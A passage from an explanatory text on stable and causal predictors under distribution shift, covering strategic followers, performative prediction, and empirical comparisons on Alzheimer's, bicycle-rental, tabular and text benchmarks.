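| average prediction | parents | 1/2 | 1/3 | install | 2/9 |
| average prediction | stable blanket | 1/2 | 1/3 | install | 0 |
| average squared prediction | parents | 1/4 | 1/9 | install | 2/9 |
| average squared prediction | stable blanket | 1/4 | 1/3 | do not install | 1/4 |

Drivers who want a low average prediction install the device under either predictor, as Theorem 3 implies. But suppose they especially dislike very high predictions, and so want a low average squared prediction. If the insurer uses the record, a third of drivers with the device get a prediction of 1. Drivers therefore do better without the device, and the insurer loses the information it hoped to use. If the insurer ignores the record, drivers install the device, and the insurer's loss is 2/9 instead of 1/4.

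### Worst-case risk as an upper bound

A leader who doesn't know the follower's aim can still limit the damage. Whatever the follower wants, the environment they choose belongs to ℰ, so

max over e in ℰ*(f) of R_e(f) ≤ max over e in ℰ of R_e(f)

The right side is the worst-case risk, which the leader can try to minimise with the methods from earlier sections. For instance, under the conditions of Theorem 5, the stable blanket has the lowest worst-case risk of all predictors.

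The two sides are equal if the follower is an adversary. But loan applicants want high scores rather than inaccurate ones, and the bound can be far too pessimistic for followers like them. Kühne and colleagues illustrate this with the two laboratory readings whose shared calibration error cancels in X_1 − X_2. In their example, the error is −1, and the follower, who wants a low average prediction, can either leave the instrument alone or turn X_1 into pure noise.

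| Predictor | Average prediction, instrument left alone | Average prediction, X_1 is noise | Leader's loss in the game | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (X_1 − X_2)/3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Always 0 (stable blanket) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Turning X_1 into noise would double the first predictor's risk, but it would also raise the average prediction, so the follower does not tamper with the instrument. A leader who minimises worst-case risk would choose the constant prediction, although the first predictor has a lower loss against this follower.

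### What the leader has to know

Other approaches to the same problem require different knowledge. *Strategic Classification* (2015) models the cost of changing each covariate, so the leader can work out in advance how people will respond to any classifier. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight estimated such costs in a large field experiment in Kenya, and the resulting decision rules did better than standard machine learning. In performative prediction, which Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) introduced, the leader doesn't need to know why people respond but must deploy a model, observe the new data and retrain. The game of Kühne and colleagues allows only one deployment. Their guarantees require the leader to know which covariates people can change and how the variables are causally related, but not how much each change costs.

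Performative prediction is also broader, because a prediction may change the mechanism of Y directly. Suppose a music service estimates the probability θ that a song will be a hit and promotes the song based on that estimate, which makes the true probability 0.3 + 0.5θ. If the service starts with an estimate of 0.3, the true probability becomes 0.45. Retraining on the new data raises the estimate to 0.45, then to 0.525, and it keeps approaching 0.6, where the estimate and the true probability agree. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable and give conditions under which retraining converges to one.

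*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) stresses that a stable point need not have the lowest risk. At the stable point here, θ = 0.6, the expected squared error is 0.24. If the service always predicted a hit (θ = 1), the true probability of a hit would be 0.8 and the error only 0.20, because the promotion would make the outcome easier to predict. This example has no invariant subset, so the stable blanket offers no protection.

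### A test in a light tunnel

Kühne and colleagues tested their approach on a physical device, a tunnel with a coloured light source and one infrared and one visible-light sensor at each of three positions. The target Y is whether the infrared reading at the first position exceeds a threshold. The seven covariates are the red, green and blue settings of the light source and the four readings at the second and third positions.

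The follower, a computer program, could change only the readings at the third position, using an extra infrared lamp and a rotating filter. It tried to minimize the average prediction. In the pooled data from the three training environments, the infrared reading at the third position strongly predicted Y. The follower had 49 candidate environments, some of which weakened or reversed this relation. For each predictor, it tried the available environments on 500 observations and chose the one with the lowest average prediction. The leader's error was then measured on a separate 500 observations.

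Published information about the device suggested a graph in which the sensors depend only on the light source, apart from the follower's changes. Under this graph, the stable blanket would contain just the three colour settings. The graph also implies that readings at different positions are independent given those settings, but tests on the training data mostly rejected this. Kühne and colleagues suspect a hidden common cause, such as background light. Adding such a cause to the graph brings the two readings at the second position into the set that replaces the stable blanket when variables are hidden.

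Stabilized classification, the version of stabilized regression for yes-or-no targets, gave the same answer without a graph. Of the 128 subsets, only the one with the colour settings and the two readings at the second position passed both the stability and prediction cut-offs. When the follower could choose among at least five environments, the resulting predictor had the lowest error, tied with one that used the same subset by design. The predictor based on the inaccurate graph was also stable, but it was less accurate because it did not use the second position.

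The predictor that used all the covariates was the only one whose average prediction the follower could lower. It also had the highest error when the follower had many environments to choose from. Even then, the follower could choose only from the 24 environments closest to a reference setting, which excluded the strongest reversals.

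## Do stable predictors do better on real data?

Most of the errors so far came from examples in which we know every mechanism. The light tunnel and the gene experiments used real measurements, but experimenters deliberately caused the shifts. The evidence is mixed for shifts that nobody designed, such as differences between age groups, seasons or hospitals. Some small studies favour stable predictors, at least when the largest error matters most. In the broadest comparison, models that used every covariate beat those that used only causes on all 16 tasks.

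### Alzheimer's disease in seven age groups

Liu and colleagues tested their method on data from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a long-running study of brain scans. They predicted each patient's score on the Functional Activities Questionnaire, a common measure of disease severity. The covariates included the volumes of 22 brain regions, the patient's sex and the number of copies of ApoE-4, a gene variant that raises the risk of the disease. The environments were age groups.

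| Age | Under 60 | 60–65 | 65–70 | 70–75 | 75–80 | 80–85 | Over 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 27 | 59 | 90 | 240 | 182 | 117 | 42 |

In each of three runs, Liu and colleagues trained on four randomly chosen groups and tested on the other three. In the causal graph they learned from the data, the disease first affects the hippocampus and the medial temporal lobe, then spreads to other regions, which agrees with earlier medical research. Three regions, including the hippocampus, appeared to be mutable. The graphical condition fails because the medial temporal lobe is a stable child of the score and also descends from a mutable child.

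The table gives the largest mean squared error in any test environment, averaged over the repeats. It also covers Liu and colleagues' simulations, which had 100 cases in each environment.

| Method | Simulation, condition holds | Simulation, condition fails | Alzheimer's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction | 1.34 | 1.86 | 1.40 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 1.86 | 2.33 | 1.18 |
| Most predictive invariant subset | 1.21 | 1.25 | 1.17 |
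| Distributionally robust optimisation | 1.36 | 1.50 | 1.18 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 1.11 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| Anchor regression | 0.94 | 1.38 | 1.14 |
| Surgery, subset with lowest validation error | 0.93 | 1.10 | 1.07 |
| Surgery, subset with lowest estimated worst-case risk | 0.93 | 1.08 | 0.89 |

In the simulations, invariant causal prediction did worse than ordinary prediction even by the worst-case measure. It is stable, but it discards so much information that its error is high everywhere. Surgery did much better with either rule for choosing the subset. When the condition failed, a variant of invariant risk minimization that also limits how much information the features carry did as well as the last row, with an error of 1.08.

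The Alzheimer's data show a clearer gain from choosing by worst-case risk. The predictors in the last two rows of the table are of the same type and differ only in how the subset was chosen, so comparing them is a fairly direct test of Liu and colleagues' main idea. Choosing by validation error gave seven brain regions and the patient's sex, while choosing by estimated worst-case risk gave six regions, four of them among those seven. Neither subset includes the medial temporal lobe, the stable variable that violates the graphical condition. Across all the subsets, lower validation errors tended to go with higher maximum errors, as in the simulations.

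The figure of 0.89 is not very reliable, partly because the whole study has only 757 patients. If prediction errors are roughly normal, a mean squared error of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.24 in a group of 27 patients and 0.08 in a group of 240. The difference between the two surgery predictors is 0.18. Some of the noise cancels because both predictors are tested on the same patients, but the three repeats also share patients, so they are not independent tests. The new method's errors in the test groups had a standard deviation of only 0.04. Sampling noise alone would usually produce more variation, even if the true error were the same at every age, so luck probably played a part.

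The causal assumptions are also doubtful. The disease causes both the questionnaire score and the shrinkage of the brain region, so the score is a proxy for the disease rather than a cause of the shrinkage. If it measures the disease imperfectly, the disease is a hidden common cause of the kind the theory rules out. Age is a risk factor for Alzheimer's, so the mechanism that produces the score may also differ between age groups. The method may tolerate these violations, since it did well, but three test groups can't show how close 0.89 is to the true worst-case risk. The comparison also leaves out a constant prediction, whose error would be useful to know because it was the best choice in the assay example.

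### Bicycle rentals in different seasons

Subbaswamy and colleagues had earlier tested surgery on 17,379 hourly records of bicycle rentals over two years. They predicted the square root of the number of rentals from temperature, how warm it felt, humidity and wind speed. Within each year, they held out each season in turn and trained on the other three, which gave eight tests. They did not know the true graph, so they proposed one in which unrecorded factors linked to the time of year influence both the weather and rentals. It treats temperature, humidity and wind speed as mutable. If that graph is right, no subset of the covariates is invariant, but surgery still works.

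Surgery had the lowest error in three of the eight tests, and anchor regression was best or tied for best in the other five. The next table summarises the eight results.

| Method | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 33.9 | 47.7 |
| Anchor regression | 33.5 | 46.7 |
| Most predictive invariant subset | 38.3 | 48.2 |
| Surgery | 34.7 | 54.8 |

Subbaswamy and colleagues note that surgery tended to win where ordinary regression had a high error, and they attribute this to surgery's stability. Surgery won in three of the four such tests, but it did even worse than ordinary regression in the fourth, the third season of the second year, which was ordinary regression's hardest test. Surgery therefore came last by the worst-case criterion. Their causal graph may be wrong, as their later results with monthly data suggested. The good results of anchor regression also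 make sense if the shifts between seasons are moderate and each season differs from the rest in much the same way as the others differ among themselves.

Their simulations of the example with aspirin and unrecorded smoking, where the graph is known, show the trade-off more clearly. Surgery always beat the predictor based on the only invariant subset, which is empty. Ordinary regression beat both in environments close to the training ones, but its error grew quickly as the prescribing policy moved further from those used in training.

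In *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, Subbaswamy and colleagues looked for the same trade-off in the bicycle data. They trained random forests, which average many decision trees, on one season and tested them on the other three. One model used all four covariates, and the other used only humidity and wind speed, which an invariance test had selected.

| Covariates used | Median error, training season | Average error, other seasons | Range of errors, other seasons |
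|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 37 | 51 | 105 |
| Humidity and wind speed | 41 | 58 | 35 |

The unstable model was better on average, even in new seasons, but its worst error was higher. Its range of 105 means that its largest error was at least 105, while the stable model's largest error was at most 58 + 35 = 93. Someone planning how many bicycles to put out each day would probably prefer the unstable model, but someone for whom one very bad season would be a disaster might not.

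Even this comparison is slightly biased toward the stable model, because the invariance test used held-out data from all four seasons, including the seasons later used for testing. Subbaswamy and colleagues repeated the random split of the data 100 times, but four seasons allow only 12 pairs of training and test seasons.

They also simulated how the choice depends on the expected shift. One unstable arrow had a strength of 5 in training, and its strength varied around 5 in new environments. The model with all the covariates had the lower average error when the standard deviation of the strength was below about 3.1, but its maximum error was higher at every standard deviation they tried.

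### Causes against all covariates in 16 tasks

Each of these studies had so few environments that chance could have reversed its result. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested this much more broadly, on 16 classification tasks with tabular data from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The tasks included predicting diabetes, income, hospital readmission and whether someone votes. Each task had its own training and test environments, which for diabetes were racial groups.

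Nastl and Hardt sorted the covariates by hand, using published research and the advice of a medical practitioner.

| Group | Criterion | Examples for diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | almost certainly affects the target, and the reverse is hard to argue | education, sex, former smoking, marital status |
| Arguably causal | the causal group, plus plausible causes, including those that the target may affect in turn | obesity, diet, alcohol, exercise |
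| Anti-causal | almost certainly an effect of the target | high blood pressure, heart disease, health insurance |

They then trained about 42,000 models, including boosted trees, neural networks and methods designed for dataset shift. For each group of covariates, they picked the models that were most accurate on validation data from the training environments.

Models with all the covariates had the highest accuracy in all 16 tasks, in both the training environments and the new ones, up to sampling error. Models with the arguably causal covariates came second, and those with only the causal covariates came last. In seven tasks the causal models did little more than predict the most common label. The models with all the covariates also lost significantly less accuracy than the causal models in a new environment in seven tasks, although one would expect stable predictors to lose less. The causal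 models lost less in only one task, hospital mortality, where they predicted the most common label for everyone.

Methods designed to find invariance did not help either. Invariant risk minimization, risk extrapolation and three related methods could be run on the eight tasks with enough training environments, and none of the methods improved on a standard model trained with the arguably causal covariates. Invariant causal prediction found causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt applied it. A standard algorithm for learning causal graphs classified the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though the reverse is more plausible.

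To check whether mistakes in sorting the covariates could explain their results, Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models. They removed causal covariates one at a time, added others one at a time to the arguably causal group, and tried 500 random subsets per task. Only a few subsets did significantly better in the new environment than the full set of covariates. These all came from one task, predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly, and they all left out the skill that the question tests. That skill is surely a cause of the answer, so these exceptions don't support choosing covariates because they are causal.

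This is strong evidence against using only causes, but weaker evidence about the other methods for choosing stable information. In five tasks, Nastl and Hardt could identify effects of the target, and adding them to the causes improved accuracy in the new environment every time. One would expect this if the mechanisms of those effects were mostly stable, though Nastl and Hardt call it astounding because the effects were of little use by themselves. The stable blanket would include effects with stable mechanisms, but nobody tested it or the surgery predictor on these tasks, so we don't know whether either would have matched the full set.

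### Why the causes lost

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, a direct reply by Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), examines the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full models. Nastl and Hardt's own plots show how much each covariate's relation to the target changed between environments. This relation changed most for many of the covariates they had labelled causal, including place of birth and race in the income task and age in the public health insurance task, and hardly changed for many of the non-causal ones. In these three tasks, the causal models therefore left out some of the most stable information.

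Machlanski and colleagues suggest that a cause can have an unstable relation to its effect because some labels are wrong or because hidden variables influence both the covariate and the target. For instance, place of birth might affect income very differently depending on why people moved. The guarantee for causes also requires that the predictor use all the parents of Y, or at least that no missing parent shifts. In the hospital mortality task, the causal group had five of the 7,491 covariates, and those are unlikely to be all the causes of death in a hospital.

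Nastl and Hardt offer another explanation, that the mechanism of Y itself often changes. Smaller classes may have improved teaching a lot in Tennessee and much less in California. If such variation is normal, as they say social scientists expect, no subset of predictors is invariant and the theory does not apply. They dispute that the theory's assumptions hold in data like these, not the theory itself.

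The size of the shift matters too. Machlanski and colleagues simulated data from the equation

Y = aX + s(b·R) + noise

where X is the causal covariate and R stands for a group of non-causal ones. (Since R appears in the equation for Y, a change in s is strictly a change in Y's mechanism, but the simulation still shows how much a changing relation can hurt.) They trained with s = 1 and tested with s = 1 and s = −1. The full model won the first test and the causal model won the second.

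Suppose all the covariates are independent with mean zero and variance 1, the noise has variance 1, and the squares of the coefficients in b add up to 1. With unlimited training data, the full model has error 1 + (1 − s)² and the causal model has error 1 + s², so the order reverses at s = 1/2.

| Strength in the new environment, s | All covariates | X only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
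| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 5.00 | 2.00 |

Ignoring the unstable relation is better only if it loses more than half its strength. Shifts in real tabular data may often be smaller than that. Nastl and Hardt reached a similar conclusion from their own simulations.

If the environments differ only by covariate shift, the best predictor is the same in all of them. Nastl and Hardt point out that it then makes sense to approximate that predictor as closely as possible using all the covariates. Flexible models often come close to it on tables with few columns.

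Nastl and Hardt measured accuracy in the particular new environments that each dataset contains, whereas minimax guarantees concern the worst possible environment. A predictor can be less accurate than another in all of these new environments and still have the lower worst-case risk, just as the constant prediction in the assay example has a higher error than predicting from surgery in most clinics. The results are therefore consistent with the guarantees. But if the bad environments never turn up in 16 datasets, a practitioner may reasonably ask how much accuracy to give up to guard against them. The answer depends on how much harm a rare failure would do, and these data are not enough to determine it.

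Nastl and Hardt name two tasks where earlier research suggests that causal methods may help. One is the pneumonia case, in which the admission policy for asthmatic patients misled the model. The other is predicting hospital mortality after a change in the hospital's information system. In both, someone who knows the setting can identify the mechanism that changes.

### Do the benchmarks contain harmful shifts?

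A similar argument had already taken place over images. In 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz published DomainBed, a benchmark that tests, under identical conditions, methods meant to work in new environments. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), they compared 14 algorithms on seven image datasets and showed that most reported gains came from inconsistent evaluation. No method, including invariant risk minimization and risk extrapolation, consistently beat ordinary training on the pooled data.

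Later benchmarks were designed to have more realistic or more varied shifts. WILDS collected ten real datasets, such as satellite images and tissue samples from different hospitals, and found that models still lost much of their accuracy in new environments, even when trained with methods that excelled on artificial tasks. NICO++, with 200,000 images, measured the shifts and found that earlier datasets covered only a narrow range.

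*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan and colleagues, 2022) examined why the algorithms failed. Many learned features that were invariant across the training environments but not in new ones. Others increased invariance everywhere but lost information needed for accurate predictions. Both failures match the theoretical weaknesses of learned features.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, blame the benchmarks more than the methods. On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the training environments are also more accurate in the new ones, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. The pattern should not be strong if the unstable features that raise accuracy in training lower it in the test. Salaudeen and colleagues find the pattern in most of the leading benchmarks and conclude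 that these cannot show whether removing unstable features helps. According to an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a benchmark can show this only if the unstable relation reverses or becomes much weaker in the test environment, as in the last rows of the previous table.

A test set may also contain harmful shifts that its overall score does not reflect. For example, 90% of the test photographs might show animals on their usual background and 10% might show them somewhere else.

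| Model | Usual background | Unusual background | All test photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the background | 95% | 40% | 89.5% |
| Ignores the background | 88% | 85% | 87.7% |

The first model has the better overall score but fails on most of the unusual photographs. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks for groups of test examples on which accuracy on the line does not hold. They found such groups, and the examples in them had something recognisable in common. Because the search looked for failures, it does not show how often a real environment would consist mainly of such examples.

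The whole argument about benchmarks has the same problem. Researchers can test protection against unstable features only on data where those features do harm. But if they accept only such benchmarks, the results will not show how common the harm is. Nastl and Hardt therefore argue that it is up to supporters of causal methods to produce real datasets where these methods succeed.

### Tests on pretrained models

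Large pretrained models have learned from far more varied data than a few hospitals can supply, which might make explicit invariance methods less necessary. *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives some support to the idea that variety in the training data is what matters. A tabular foundation model learns from many prediction tasks, then predicts a column of a new table from a few labelled rows, without further training. Any column can be the target and any subset of the others can be the covariates, so a single table with ten columns can supply about 5,000 tasks.

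The experiment kept the tables the same and varied only the number of tasks. With five tasks, the model was barely better than chance on new tables. With tens of thousands, it did well, and the number of tasks mattered more than the amount of data. The experiment tested transfer to new problems, so it does not show what happens when one mechanism changes within the same problem. It also did not test whether adding an invariance method would help.

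Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) compared invariance methods on text in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, under a shift strong enough to satisfy critics of earlier benchmarks. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to classify texts from two sources, such as two hospitals. In training, the positive label was four times as common in one source as in the other, and in the test the ratio was reversed. A model that recognises the source from its style and uses it to guess the label will therefore do well in training and badly in the test.

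The table gives each method's accuracy in the test for the group where it did worst, with groups defined by source and label.

| Method | Drug abuse in clinical notes | Death in hospital | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
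| Upsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Downsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

Invariant risk minimization added 0.02 on average, which is within the variation between training runs. Most of the other invariance methods that Tan and colleagues tried did no better. Mild shifts cannot explain these results, because the relation between source and label reversed completely and accuracy on the line did not hold. The methods were also given the source of every training text.

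Downsampling, a much simpler step, gave the best results. It discards training cases until the label is equally common in both sources. Suppose each source has 1,000 texts, with 200 positive ones in the first and 800 in the second. Keeping 200 texts from each combination of source and label leaves only 800 of the 2,000, but the source no longer carries any information about the label. Upsampling achieves the same balance by repeating the rarer cases. Both methods have much the same effect as surgery. This test therefore favours removing a known unstable relation directly over using penalties that try to discover invariance.

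That requires knowing which relation will change and having a record of it. The experiments covered only two sources at a time, one strength of the relation in training, and one direction of shift. With hundreds of sources, some combinations would have too few cases to balance. Neither study tested reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, so the results may not apply to them.

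Tan and colleagues also varied the strength of the relation between source and label in the test data. Accuracy in the worst group fell almost linearly as the test data moved away from the training data, and the strength of the relation explained between 86% and 97% of the variation in accuracy. Training accuracy did not reliably predict accuracy after the shift. A hospital could run the same test before it adopts a model by resampling its held-out records so that the suspect relation weakens and then reverses.
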